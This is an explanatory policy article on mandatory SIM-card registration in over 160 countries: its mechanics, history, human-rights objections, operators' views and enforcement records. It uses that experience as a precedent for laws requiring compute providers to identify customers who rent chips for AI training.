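# Mandatory SIM-card registration as a precedent for compute customer identification

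## SIM registration and compute customer identification: the basics

Mandatory SIM registration is a legal duty to link each SIM card, the chip that identifies a subscriber to a mobile network, to an identified person before the card works or keeps working. More than 160 countries impose it, mostly with the stated aim of fighting crime and terrorism. Compute customer identification is a newer duty that requires companies to identify their customers if they rent out the large amounts of computing power used to train and run AI models. The United States adopted such a rule in November 2026. Both are identity mandates, meaning laws that make proof of identity a condition of using a service, but experience with SIM registration goes back more than twenty years.

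### The prepaid SIM

SIM stands for Subscriber Identity Module. The card (or the eSIM, a software version built into newer phones) stores a subscriber number and a secret key. When a phone connects, the network sends it a random number, the card combines that number with its key, and the network, which holds a copy of the key, checks the result. This proves that the right card is present without using anyone's name. *Missed Connections*, a law-journal article by Krishnakumar on the spread of registration laws, explains that users can move the card to another handset and keep their access.

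Mobile operators usually collect customers' names for billing. A customer on a monthly contract uses the service first and pays later, so the operator wants a name, an address and perhaps a credit check. A prepaid customer pays first, and the operator deducts each call from the balance. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* recounts a 2017 debate in which an Irish minister said that operators don't need extra information from prepaid customers to secure future payments. A shop can therefore sell a prepaid SIM without recording who bought it, unless a law forbids this. Americans call a cheap phone bought this way a "burner".

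Most buyers have ordinary reasons for choosing prepaid. *Privacy Rights and Prepaid Communication Services* (2006), a survey by the Centre for Policy Research on Science and Technology for Canada's privacy commissioner, described phones and airtime vouchers sold for cash in grocery stores and gas stations. Typical customers included people with poor credit, teenagers, immigrants, travellers, and occasional users who did not want a contract. In much of the world, prepaid is the usual way to buy phone service. *Access to Mobile Services and Proof-of-Identity* (Theodorou and Yongo, 2018), a study for the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, counted 5.9 billion prepaid connections in 2017, 76% of all mobile connections. In Africa the share was 95%.

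An unregistered SIM gives only limited anonymity, because the operator's equipment still logs which numbers the line calls and which masts it connects to, and investigators can sometimes use those records to identify a person. When a SIM is registered, a name is on file from the start.

### How a registration works

Papua New Guinea is a convenient example because its telecommunications regulator, NICTA, set out the whole procedure in one text, the draft *SIM Card Registration (Amendment and Consolidation) Regulation 2026* (2026). The draft's deadlines have passed, and NICTA later backed away from some of its requirements, but the sequence of steps resembles that in many other countries.

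First the customer proves who they are. Under the draft, adults provide a national digital identity called SevisPass, and foreign visitors provide a passport and local contact details. A parent registers the SIM of a child aged 12 or under. For a company, the operator records the firm's name, registered office and registration number, and the digital identity of at least one authorised representative. Accepted proof varies widely elsewhere. GSMA's *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users* mentions examples ranging from identity cards and passports to a letter from a village chief.

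A shop assistant or the operator's staff then record the customer's details, typically name, date of birth and address, and link them to the SIM and its phone number. In many countries the process stops there. Others add verification, which means checking the identity against a government database, a chip in the document, or biometrics such as a fingerprint or face scan. GSMA notes that an operator can only verify a document or thumbprint against an official database in which the state has already logged it. Without such a database, forged cards and clerks' typing errors go into the register unnoticed. In the Philippines, which has one, the operator Smart now compares subscribers' details with the national identity registry through a government platform, according to Telecompaper's *Smart integrates National ID authentication into SIM registration process*.

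An operator can verify a customer's fingerprint without keeping a copy of it. The Papua New Guinea draft bars operators from storing raw biometric data unless a law expressly allows it. They keep the SIM and phone numbers, the line's status, limited metadata and a token confirming that the check succeeded.

The operator may activate the SIM only after these steps. Activation opens full access to calls, messages and data. The operator then keeps the record in its database for the life of the line and for some time afterwards, at least six months in the Papua New Guinea draft. In Japan, operators keep it for three years after the contract ends.

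Police can then ask whose line it is. Under the Papua New Guinea draft, a request must be in writing and give the officer's rank, the legal basis and the purpose. An operator that hands data to an unauthorised person risks a fine of up to 50,000 kina for each SIM affected. Japanese law also lets a police station chief ask an operator to confirm a subscriber's identity again if the chief has reasonable grounds to think that someone is using the line for fraud, extortion or another listed crime. The operator may withhold service until the subscriber answers, so the register helps to shut lines down as well as trace them.

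The last step applies to people who already had a SIM when the law took effect. Governments usually set a deadline and order operators to cut off lines that are still unregistered after it. Belgium allowed six months, ending in June 2017. A suspended line can keep some service. The Papua New Guinea draft defines a "limited access" state in which the phone still receives calls and messages and can reach emergency numbers and the operator's call centre.

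Registration ties a SIM to the person who registered it, who may not be the person using the phone. A straw registrant is someone whose name is on a SIM or account that somebody else uses. The Papua New Guinea draft calls this arrangement "proxy registration" and allows it only for dependants. It also limits each person to six active SIMs, which makes it harder for one willing registrant to supply many users.

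### Two decades of spread

Krishnakumar divides the history into three phases, running from 2000 to 2005, from 2006 to 2014, and from 2015 onward.

Researchers questioned people in 24 countries, nearly all of them wealthy, for a 2006 survey for Canada's privacy commissioner. They did so during 2005, after reports that terrorists had used mobile phones to coordinate their activities and detonate bombs. Nine countries required registration: Australia, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Norway, Slovakia, South Africa and Switzerland. All nine gave law enforcement and national security as the reason, and some added emergency services or public directories. At least six others had considered and rejected registration: Greece and Poland, which have since adopted it, and Canada, the Czech Republic, Ireland and the Netherlands, which have not.

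In the second phase, registration laws spread widely through Africa, including to Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana. Europe stayed divided. In 2012 the European Commission asked member states what they gained from registration and concluded that a single EU approach would bring no benefit, which left each government to decide for itself.

Several did so in the third phase. Poland passed a mandate in June 2016 as part of a counterterrorism package, citing the NATO summit and World Youth Day it was about to host. Germany tightened its existing rules in 2017, and Austria's mandate took effect in 2019. In the Philippines, President Duterte vetoed a registration bill in April 2022, apparently because it had grown to cover social media accounts, and President Marcos signed a SIM-only version that October.

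The most recent count, for 2024/25, is in *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens*, by the consumer technology site Comparitech. A comparison with the earlier counts follows.

| Date | Countries with a mandate | Of which require biometrics | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9 of 24 surveyed | not counted | Centre for Policy Research on Science and Technology |
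| Before 2018 | around 90 | not counted | GSMA |
| 2018 | 147 | 11 | Theodorou and Yongo |
| December 2018 | at least 150 | not counted | Krishnakumar |
| Early 2021 | 157 | 14 | Privacy International |
| 2024/25 | over 160 | just over 35 | Comparitech |

These figures are reliable enough to show the trend, but not for finer detail. The compilers used different sources, so part of the increase from 90 to 147 may reflect more complete counting. The country lists also contain errors. Privacy International's list shows the Bahamas and Samoa as both having and not having a mandate.

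The United States and the United Kingdom had no SIM registration mandate in 2005 and still had none in Comparitech's 2024/25 list, although American lawmakers have tried to introduce one. Comparitech also lists Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Portugal, Israel and New Zealand as having no mandate. Lithuania and Serbia, which had no mandate in 2021, have since adopted one. Mauritius withdrew its mandate in December 2024 and told operators to delete the photographs they had stored.

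### From recording to verifying

The number of mandates has nearly levelled off because few countries are left without one, but the amount of proof they demand is rising quickly. Of the 147 countries that Theodorou and Yongo counted in 2018, only 16 let operators check a customer's details against a central government database. The number of countries demanding biometrics has roughly tripled since then, and in 2026 several governments were rewriting older laws to demand more proof.

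For example, the communications regulator in South Africa, one of the nine early adopters, has drafted rules that would have operators check new and existing subscribers' biometrics against the home affairs department's records (McLeod, 2026, *Icasa wants your fingerprint before you can get a Sim card*). The rules would also limit each person to five numbers.

Papua New Guinea has required SIM registration since 2016, with deactivation for SIMs not registered by the deadline (Watson, 2020). NICTA reopened the rules because, it said, mobile service had become central to banking, payments and government services. In December 2025 the responsible minister announced that every adult would need a SevisPass and would have to link their SIMs to it (PNG Department of ICT, *Update of SIM Card Registration Regulation in Accordance with Digital ID Policy*, 2025). The draft regulation gave existing subscribers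 until 30 June 2026.

The two large private operators, Digicel and Vodafone, objected. Digicel wanted the digital identity system finished and widely adopted before it became compulsory. Vodafone pointed to low internet use, limited digital literacy and gaps in civil registration, and asked for up to 36 months to re-verify existing lines. The National Intelligence Office supported both the digital identity requirement and biometrics. In March 2026 the regulator, NICTA, sided largely with the operators. In its *SIM Registration Regulation (Amendment and Consolidation) 2026 Consultation Response to Comments Report* (2026), it called a digital identity mandate premature and promised not to require biometrics "at this stage". By October, however, the government was finalising rules requiring SIM cards to be linked to the digital identity system, with a token-based biometric check and a 12-month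 transition (Macdonald, *PNG finalizes rules linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID*, 2026).

Japan will tighten its rules in two ways from 1 April 2027. One change affects how shops check identity documents, which staff can currently accept just by looking at them. Under an ordinance of 27 July 2026, the shop will normally have to read the data on the document's embedded chip, according to *携帯電話契約の本人確認の見直し* (2026) in the Japanese compliance newsletter AML/CFTニュース. If it does not, the operator must also confirm the customer's address by sending mail that the post office will not forward, so the customer cannot complete the process on the spot. The ordinance has no transitional period, and Telecompaper's *Operators flag implementation challenges to Japan's new SIM verification rules* reports industry worries about cost and whether customers are ready.

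The other change, made by a law passed in May 2026, extends Japan's mandate beyond SIMs that carry voice calls to data-only SIMs, which are popular with tourists. According to 日本時事新聞's report on the draft implementing order, *データ通信の契約も本人確認、27年4月から 警察が確認を求められる罪にフィッシングなど追加 政令案* (2026), operators will have to check existing data-only customers as well as new ones, by a date the ministry has yet to set, and may refuse service to those who do not cooperate. The draft order also adds phishing, unauthorised computer access and the trade in bank accounts to the crimes for which police can demand a fresh identity check. In *携帯音声通信事業者による契約者等の本人確認等及び携帯音声通信役務の不正な利用の防止に関する法律の一部を改正する法律*, two communications ministry officials, 園部 and 近藤, attribute the law to increasingly varied and sophisticated fraud. They add that it lets operators refuse to serve more than a set number of devices per person and provides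 another way to identify foreigners who have no address in Japan.

### Compute and its customers

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and the largest jobs use thousands of them in data centers. US export controls measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000.

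Few organisations own such chips in large numbers, and many AI developers rent them. A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power, directly or through resellers. Customers usually buy infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means they rent processing, storage or networking and run their own software on it. With a finished product such as a chatbot, by contrast, the company that runs the product also handles every request. An IaaS provider knows how much capacity a customer uses and who pays, but it may know little about what the customer is doing with the machines. Phone operators similarly carry calls without listening to them.

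The duty that governments now want to place on these providers is modelled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, which require a bank to identify its customers and assess the risk each one poses. When the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. SIM registration tends to require less information about companies. The Papua New Guinea draft, for instance, requires a company to name a representative but not its owner. This difference matters for compute because the customers renting thousands of chips are nearly always organisations.

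Mandatory SIM registration is relevant to compute because it is in effect a very large trial of an identity mandate on digital infrastructure. In 2017, 92% of the world's prepaid connections, some 5.4 billion, were in countries with a mandate. Countries can also be compared, since some never adopted a mandate, a few dropped theirs, and the rest require anything from recording a name to scanning a face. Applying this experience to compute is still an inference that combines separate literatures on phones and AI, and it holds only to the extent that phone service and compute are alike.

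Three positions recur in those literatures. Privacy International and other critics of registration argue that people should not have to identify themselves to access communication, because registration laws expose people to surveillance, shut out those without identity papers, and fail to solve the problems that governments cite. Supporters argue that registration gives police a usable lead and deters abuse if operators verify identities and the state enforces the rules. Advocates of compute customer identification argue that providers should know who rents enough computing power for the most capable AI models, so that governments can see who could build or run them.

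## The case against making identity a condition of access

Critics of SIM registration object first to its reach. A wiretap order concerns a suspect, and a judge can ask what evidence the police have against that person. A registration law takes every subscriber's name in advance, in case a few of them later matter to the police. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A mandate burdens all users, and nearly all of them will never use a phone to commit a crime.
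2. Determined offenders can get round it.
3. It therefore yields little security, while everyone else loses the ability to communicate anonymously.
4. A state may restrict privacy only if the restriction is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it.
5. Mandatory registration fails that test.

The burden of registration, the ease of evading it and the security it provides are empirical questions. Crime statistics cannot settle the value of anonymity or the principle that a state must justify restricting it, because these are claims about rights. Both kinds of claim matter to the burden of proof. Krishnakumar writes that governments have offered only anecdotes, and no empirical evidence, that registration prevents attacks or helps the police. If a government must show that a restriction is necessary before imposing it, this lack of evidence is enough to defeat the mandate, but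 if a legislature may act on a reasonable belief that the police need the names, the question remains open.

### Who needs anonymity

Privacy International's *101*, an explainer on SIM registration, describes anonymity as almost the only protection that whistleblowers, journalists and opposition politicians have in repressive countries. Anonymity also matters to people who fear harassment, including women and sexual minorities. Because most social media services now ask for a working mobile number, SIM registration laws also link people's names to their online accounts, even though the laws do not mention those accounts.

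The group also worries about what a government might do with the register. Officials could match phone numbers with voting preferences or health records to identify political opponents or people living with HIV. Privacy International, citing GSMA figures, reports that only 59% of countries with a mandate had a privacy or data protection framework, and that 6% required operators to give subscribers' details to the authorities without waiting for a request. David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended in 2015 that states stop requiring SIM registration and not make identification a condition of using digital communications and online services generally.

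The best reply is that a prepaid SIM already gave little anonymity, because operators logged calls and locations, and that a well-drafted law lets operators release a name only in response to a written request that states its legal basis. This is reasonable in a country with working courts, but it fails where operators hand over the whole register without being asked. Accepting it also means trusting future governments as well as the present one.

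Privacy International points out that criminals can evade registration by cloning SIMs, using foreign ones on roaming, or switching to internet and satellite phones. It also cites Mexico, which repealed its first register after three years. The evidence is weaker for its claim that registration has proved ineffective in countries that adopted it. Four of the countries named in the explainer, including Canada and Ireland, rejected a mandate and so can't show how one performs.

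Supporters can answer that a law may be useful even if determined offenders get past it. Situational crime prevention, a theory that Krishnakumar discusses alongside his case studies, attributes much crime to opportunity, so making an offence a little harder or riskier should deter some people. Someone who makes hoax calls on impulse may not go looking for a foreign SIM. This reply is strongest for petty, opportunistic offences and weakest for terrorism, which is the reason governments usually give for the law.

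The same arguments are now in use in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in 2026 that phone companies identify their customers. The proposal is mainly a measure against spam calls, but according to Fortune (2026), the FCC's filing also mentions investigating "fraud, espionage, or influence operations that undermine national security". Such a wide list of purposes makes proportionality harder to judge, since a measure that is reasonable against espionage may be excessive against spam calls.

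Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told 404 Media that losing burner phones would hurt people on low incomes and victims of domestic violence. In The Week's *Burner phones could soon be illegal in the US*, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects little effect on scams because most scammers "will have no trouble creating fake documentation or identities". Quintin's objection is strongest where shops record the details on an identity document without checking them. Forged documents are much less useful if the operator checks them against a government database, but a scammer can still pay someone with a real document to register the SIM.

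### The operators' objection

GSMA also opposes making registration mandatory, mostly on practical grounds. Its *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* says governments "should not mandate it". It calls the link between registration and lower crime "perceived but unproven" and warns that strict requirements could exclude refugees and others without identity papers, or create a market in fraudulently registered SIMs.

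The association does not oppose registration itself, and says that registered customers can use services that depend on identity, such as mobile money, e-health and e-government. This is the best reply to the complaint that registration only burdens users, but it supports voluntary registration better than a mandate. A customer who wants mobile money can show identification for that service without a law that disconnects everyone who hasn't registered.

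Since most governments have ignored its main advice, GSMA also advises them on how to run a mandate. In a white paper, GSMA (2013) asked governments to fully assess the costs and benefits first and to consult the operators, who know best how to implement the rules. GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016) contains 18 pages of recommendations for implementation. In its current policy, GSMA adds that the proof of identity governments demand should suit the share of people who hold official identification and the timetable of any national identity scheme. GSMA also asks governments there to settle the requirements before starting and to contribute to operators' running costs.

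Operators often pay for the system themselves. The Philippine law required the country's three operators to build a registration mechanism at their own expense and by the government's deadline, according to the Inquirer's *Confidentiality of SIM data*. *Uneven Connections*, a book on mobile phones in Papua New Guinea, describes operators there doing, at their own cost, statistical work that the state had proved incapable of doing. Privacy International says operators may pass such costs on to customers.

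This gives GSMA's members a financial reason to oppose mandates, so GSMA's complaints about cost deserve some caution. But GSMA also says that a good verification system lets operators develop digital identity services, so they may recover some of what they spend on registration.

### The test in human rights law

Krishnakumar makes the proportionality argument in legal terms, testing registration against Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty binds most states, and the article forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy or correspondence. He asks whether registration interferes with privacy, whether the interference is lawful, and whether it is reasonable rather than arbitrary. He also considers freedom of expression under the same treaty, and the European Convention and Charter.

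Interference with privacy is the easiest point for critics to establish, since registration compels people to hand over personal details and keeps them available to the state. Supporters can fairly say that a name reveals much less than a recording of a call, but this affects how serious the interference is and hardly affects whether it occurs.

Legality requires an act of parliament that is clear enough for people to know what operators keep and when officials may see it, and that limits officials' discretion. Papua New Guinea's draft sets conditions on police requests, so it meets this requirement better than a rule that lets any officer ask. Governments can usually meet this objection by redrafting the law.

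Redrafting a law does less to fix arbitrariness, because a lawful measure can still be unreasonable. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, expects surveillance laws to be necessary and proportionate. In practice, that means asking whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it advances that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Fighting terrorism is clearly a legitimate aim, so critics focus on the other three questions.

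Krishnakumar's article finds no public evidence that burner phones do more harm to security than registered phones. It also notes that the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have not required registration, though they are frequent targets of terrorist plots. But terrorists in New York and Paris reportedly used unregistered prepaid phones, according to the article, and a US appeals court has called burners "difficult to trace and a favored tool of drug dealers".

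Those three countries show that some states can fight terrorism without a SIM register, but all three have sophisticated security services. A police force with fewer other sources may need the names more. Less intrusive measures, such as preserving call records or seeking a warrant once a suspect emerges, also don't give the police the same information as a register. If a shop sells a SIM for cash and records nothing, the police can't get the buyer's name from the operator later, however strong their suspicion.

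The treaty does not settle which side is right. The committee has given states little detail on what makes a surveillance law proportionate, and Krishnakumar reports that national courts have reached different conclusions about registration.

### What a name adds to an investigation

Registration advances its aim only if police can make use of a subscriber's name. Krishnakumar examines this through four hypothetical cases: a lost phone, a bomb plot, an attack on several sites, and a lone actor or autonomous cell. In any such case, a name helps only if investigators already have a SIM or phone number to look up, the name on file belongs to the user or to someone who can lead them to the user, and the police have no other equally quick way to get the name.

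These conditions can be applied to the same four situations, independently of Krishnakumar's answers. A lost phone is the most favourable case for registration, since investigators have the SIM and its owner probably had no reason to hide. Even if the handset is locked, the register gives them the registered owner's name. But if a thief dropped the phone, that name is the victim's.

SIM registration is much less useful against a bomb plot. The plotters have time to obtain SIMs in other people's names. Before the attack, the police may have no number to look up, and they can't pick out the dangerous people from a list of millions of subscribers. But if an informant or a foreign agency gives them a number, knowing the user's real name could save days of surveillance.

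After an attack on several sites, investigators need to move quickly because accomplices may still be at large. Call records can show which phones were in contact, even without names. A register could then link one of those numbers to a person and an address, and one member's careless registration might expose the group.

A lone attacker makes few incriminating calls and may not expect to escape, so they may carry a phone registered in their own name. Before the attack, the police may have no suspicious number to investigate, and afterward they can often identify the attacker by other means.

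A discussion paper by the Council of the EU (2025) is more optimistic about prevention, arguing that police struggle to stop crimes at the planning stage if they cannot monitor and identify suspects. This is true of suspects whose numbers the police already have. The paper also asked member states whether they would support common European rules on registration and whether, in their experience, criminals use unregistered SIMs. Officials were therefore still gathering basic evidence more than a decade after the European Commission's 2012 inquiry.

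### Objections to identifying cloud customers

Many of these arguments reappeared when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that infrastructure providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Civil-liberties groups, hosting companies and trade associations filed critical comments that spring.

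The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, explained that a rule about foreigners would burden Americans too, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign unless the others prove that they are not. Foreign visitors can get a driver's licence, so customers would need to show a US passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. Providers would face audits, so many would keep copies of these documents.

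Foreign customers would give up more information. Providers would have to record their payment details and the time and internet address of each login, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. The group called this disproportionate because it would apply to all foreign customers, whatever risk they posed. It also warned that the records would make providers attractive targets for the hackers the rule was meant to stop. It proposed that providers destroy identity documents promptly after checking them and keep less information for less time.

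Its main legal objection was to the proposed requirement that providers report to the government if they knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, generally requires officials to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant before a provider hands over such customer records. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised the same conflict, and also raised the concern that the rule would harm civil society organisations around the world.

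The reply is that this objection applies to automatic reporting but not to identification itself. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that the record-keeping duties raised no problem under the 1986 law. A rule that left customer records with the provider until officials obtained the proper legal order would avoid the conflict.

Neither the Center's comment nor the Global Network Initiative's summary of its own comment mentions SIM registration, although both organisations have addressed the subject elsewhere. The Global Network Initiative's *Rights-Respecting Responses to Government Requirements for SIM Card Registration* is a training exercise on how phone companies and others can respond to such laws. The Center's Sydney Saubestre told Fortune that the FCC's phone proposal was "misguided and counterproductive". The Center was milder on cloud computing, where it supported the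 government's aim and asked it to amend the rule.

Businesses put more weight on cost and effectiveness. Several trade associations argued in a joint letter, published by the technology industry group CCIA (2024), that customer identification "will do little to address the national security concerns" behind the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such requirements costly, especially for small firms, and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the government's goal but predicted that the rule would fail. In a separate comment, CCIA (2024) said the department had no authority to make providers collect information about purely American transactions.

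The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), which represents hosting companies and similar firms, expressed "grave concerns". In its full submission, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), it also asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they were training. That would spare providers from inspecting customers' work, but a customer with something to hide could lie. The Consumer Choice Center objected on behalf of consumers in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), and warned of a threat to free speech online.

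The strongest reply to the business groups is that they were commenting on a rule for infrastructure customers of every size. A hacker can do damage from one cheap server, rented under a false name and abandoned within days. A company training a leading AI model needs thousands of chips for weeks, so there are far fewer such customers and each can be checked more thoroughly. A rule limited to these large customers would also exempt small ones, which answers much of the privacy complaint.

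Some critics preferred watching for abuse to starting with customers' identities. The Chamber wanted the government to encourage good practice in detecting and limiting abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, was working with the Cyber Threat Alliance on programs to deter abuse, possibly run by a consortium of providers. The proposal might have exempted providers with such a program from the identification requirement. Watching for abuse works better for cyberattacks, which often leave traces such as floods of traffic or complaints from victims, than for AI training. A training run for a dangerous model can look much like one for a harmless model, and the harm may come only after the customer has stopped renting the chips.

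## The case for registration that is checked and enforced

Supporters of SIM registration can accept much of what critics say about existing registers. They answer that operators should check identities against official records, and that the state should punish people who sell or lend registered SIMs.

### Deterrence, attribution and cost

Governments often say simply that registration fights crime, but it could do so in three ways, each of which predicts something different.

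Shandjemwene, a former military police officer, claims in *The Crime-Fighting Benefits of SIM Card Registration* that registration deters crime, meaning that people commit fewer offences because they expect the police to trace their phones. If the claim is right, offences should fall after a mandate takes effect. But would-be offenders have little to fear from a register that never leads the police to anyone.

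The attribution argument is that a register helps the police solve more cases, or solve them sooner, by linking a phone number to a person. European governments rely heavily on this argument. The Swedish government's *Registrering av kontantkort* (2022), the bill that introduced registration there, says that criminals very commonly use anonymous prepaid cards, which deprives investigators of important and sometimes decisive information. According to IceNews, Fredrik Joelsson, a fraud officer in the Swedish city of Västerås, said that the phone numbers in criminal investigations almost never have a registered owner. That shows that offenders choose anonymous SIMs when they are on sale, but it doesn't show what offenders would do once they are no longer sold. Moldova's government makes the same argument for its own draft law, citing phone fraud and false bomb threats, according to Mai Sigur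 în UE's *A new step toward preventing fraud and scams*.

The third mechanism is cost. A fraud ring that sends scam texts from thousands of numbers needs thousands of SIMs, and registration should make each one more expensive. Swedish police expected the law to make it harder for criminals to keep using burner phones for short periods, according to The Local's *How will Sweden's ban on unregistered pre-paid phone sims affect foreigners?* (2022). Cost should matter most for high-volume offences, because a kidnapper who needs one SIM for one call can easily absorb a higher price.

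A count of offences directly tests only whether registration deters crime. Suppose a country has 1,000 phone frauds a year both before and after a mandate, but the police now solve 300 of them instead of 100. The count is unchanged, even though registration has helped the police identify offenders, as supporters of attribution promised. Higher costs for fraudsters may lower the count, but they could also absorb those costs by choosing richer victims. And if victims think the police can now trace a number, more of them may report the crime, which would raise the count.

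Police figures from the Philippines show how easily such counts mislead. Inquirer News' *Cybercrimes still up despite SIM registration law* (2023) reports that police recorded 4,104 cybercrimes involving SIMs in the first half of 2023, while subscribers were registering, up 190% on a year earlier. Six months later, the police credited registration with a 42.9% fall in all cybercrime, according to Manila Bulletin's *SIM registration works, PNP records 42.9% reduction in cybercrime after full implementation* (2024). They had compared 14,893 cases from January to July with 6,385 from August to December, after operators cut off unregistered SIMs. But 42.9% is the second count as a share of the first, not the size of the fall, and the first period was two months longer. The monthly average fell by about 40%. This corrected figure does not show whether registration caused the fall or how many cases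 the police solved.

### Recording without checking

Supporters argue that early schemes failed because operators recorded identities without verifying them. Theodorou and Yongo found that in 2018 only 16 of the 147 countries with a mandate (11%) let operators check customers' identities against a database. In 85% of the countries, operators only had to copy customers' documents or record the details. Four of the 11 countries that required biometrics gave operators no official record to compare them with. *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2021* (Yongo 2021) reports that the share of countries allowing database checks had risen only to 13% by early 2021.

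These figures help the supporters' case because a study that compares countries with and without a mandate is mostly comparing anonymous SIMs with unchecked registration. A finding of no effect would therefore be weak evidence about whether verified schemes work.

Nigeria was one of the four countries that collected biometrics without an official record to check them against. Operators photographed and fingerprinted customers, but GSMA noted in 2016 that professional criminals could still register with forged documents. A fingerprint might help confirm a suspect's identity after an arrest, but it would not lead the police to a suspect who had registered under a false name and address.

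Pakistan began registering SIM cards with paper forms in 2008, a method GSMA describes as unreliable and ineffective. In 2014 the government required shops to check the buyer's fingerprint against the national identity database before activating a new SIM, and after a terrorist attack that December it extended the check to every SIM already in use. Within three months subscribers had re-registered 108 million SIMs, and operators disconnected the other 27 million. The state could move this fast because it already had an electronic identity register, and it waived the fee it normally charges operators for each check.

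Pakistan's experience shows that a government with a good identity register can verify a whole country's phone lines quickly. It is weaker evidence about the effect on crime, since the benefits GSMA lists are better customer records, new services and easier access to mobile money.

### Closing the gaps

A database check is meant to catch forged documents and invented people. The operator sends the customer's details to the authority that keeps the identity register, and the authority replies whether they match, usually without showing the operator its own record. Shop staff then don't have to judge whether a document is genuine. Australian law enforcement agencies, quoted by GSMA, found that people could get round identity checks fairly easily because documents are hard to validate in a shop. GSMA's *Understanding Capture and Validate KYC Processes* (2019) rates schemes with such a check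 as giving the highest assurance that registrants are who they claim to be.

A customer can still pass a database check with someone else's genuine details. When Norway tightened its rules, digitalisation minister Karianne Tung said it had been too easy to open a subscription in another person's name, according to Commsrisk. Biometric checks also require a fingerprint or face that matches the official record, so a stolen identity number is no longer enough.

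Biometrics can also expose fraud in an existing register. Since January 2022, Indian officials have blocked almost 500,000 irregularly registered SIMs in Mewat, a region of just over a million people, and used facial recognition software to identify many of them, according to Biometric Update's *Indian officials use facial recognition to identify thousands of fraudulent SIM cards*.

Neither check stops a straw registrant with a genuine document, so some governments also cap the number of SIMs per person. Under Pakistan's limit of five, a ring that wants 10,000 SIMs has to recruit at least 2,000 people, each of whom might be caught or talk to the police. The limit depends on good verification, since someone with ten false identities can register fifty SIMs.

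SIM sellers can also cheat. The Star's *Fake registration SIMply rampant* (2026) reports that Malaysia's communications regulator blames improper registrations mainly on abuse by distributors and misuse of identity information. Some people do not know that a SIM is registered in their name. The regulator therefore audits SIM purchases in shops and online, and compares subscriber data with the national registration department's records.

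Liability for sellers and registrants is meant to make such cheating risky. Police in Singapore may take action against people who resell a SIM, let someone else use it, help others to register or hold several without a legitimate reason. The Singapore Police Force's *44 persons investigated for suspected involvement in fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2025) warns of up to three years in prison, and its *72 persons investigated for suspected involvement in registering SIM cards* (2026) announces a larger round of investigations. Sweden also puts a duty on the operator, which must normally cut off a prepaid service if someone other than the registered subscriber is using it, according to a committee report of the Riksdag.

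These penalties matter only if the authorities apply them. Philippine police carried out 55 operations against online sellers of registered SIMs in 2024 and arrested 65 people, six of whom had been convicted by January 2025, according to The Manila Times (2025). South African authorities conducted only 27 investigations in five years, with one arrest, later withdrawn, and no convictions, according to a complaint quoted by Cape Argus (2025). The same complaint cites police statistics that 62% of extortion cases involve unregistered SIMs, although the country had required registration for well over a decade. Supporters of registration can fairly say that South Africa hardly enforced its law.

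### Indonesia, the Philippines and South Africa

Indonesia is now running one of the largest tests of checked registration. A 2026 ministerial regulation requires face verification for new subscribers and for anyone replacing a SIM. Before that, customers registered with their national identity number and family card number, and existing customers may keep lines registered that way.

Biometric registration grew quickly. Khalisha (2026), in *Biometric SIM registration hit 9.3 million as govt cracks down on misuse*, reported a total of 9.3 million by 21 July. Nafian (2026), in *41,49 Juta Orang Sudah Registrasi Biometrik untuk Nomor HP*, reported 41.49 million by October, more than twice the ministry's target for the end of the year. But 86% of Indonesia's about 297 million active subscribers have not had a face check, and a fraudster who can get hold of an older line does not need to pass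 one.

The ministry wants to prevent registration under fake identities and curb the use of phone numbers in cybercrime, according to Antara News' *Indonesia's biometric SIM card registration reaches 10 million users* (2026). The minister, Meutya Hafid, also said that the system protects citizens' identity numbers and makes it easier for people to find out if someone else is using theirs. The ministry's secretary general repeated the first two aims at an International Telecommunication Union conference in Doha in November, according to Prayoga's *Komdigi Pamer Kebijakan Registrasi SIM Card Pakai Verifikasi Wajah di Qatar* (2026). Protecting identity numbers is a more modest aim than reducing crime, and easier to assess, because the ministry could count how many people find SIMs that someone else registered with their number.

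Indonesian operators support biometric SIM card registration but want lower fees (Khalisha, 2026, *Industry backs biometric SIM card registration, seeks lower fees*). Their position is softer than that of the GSMA, which generally opposes mandates.

The Philippines is adding verification to a law that at first relied on documents. The 2022 act required buyers to present a valid government ID. Congressman Ralph Tulfo warned at the time that people without one "will probably use the identity of someone else", and asked for safeguards. Checks by the mobile operator Smart against the national identity registry should make subscriber records more accurate and reduce identity fraud, according to Telecompaper.

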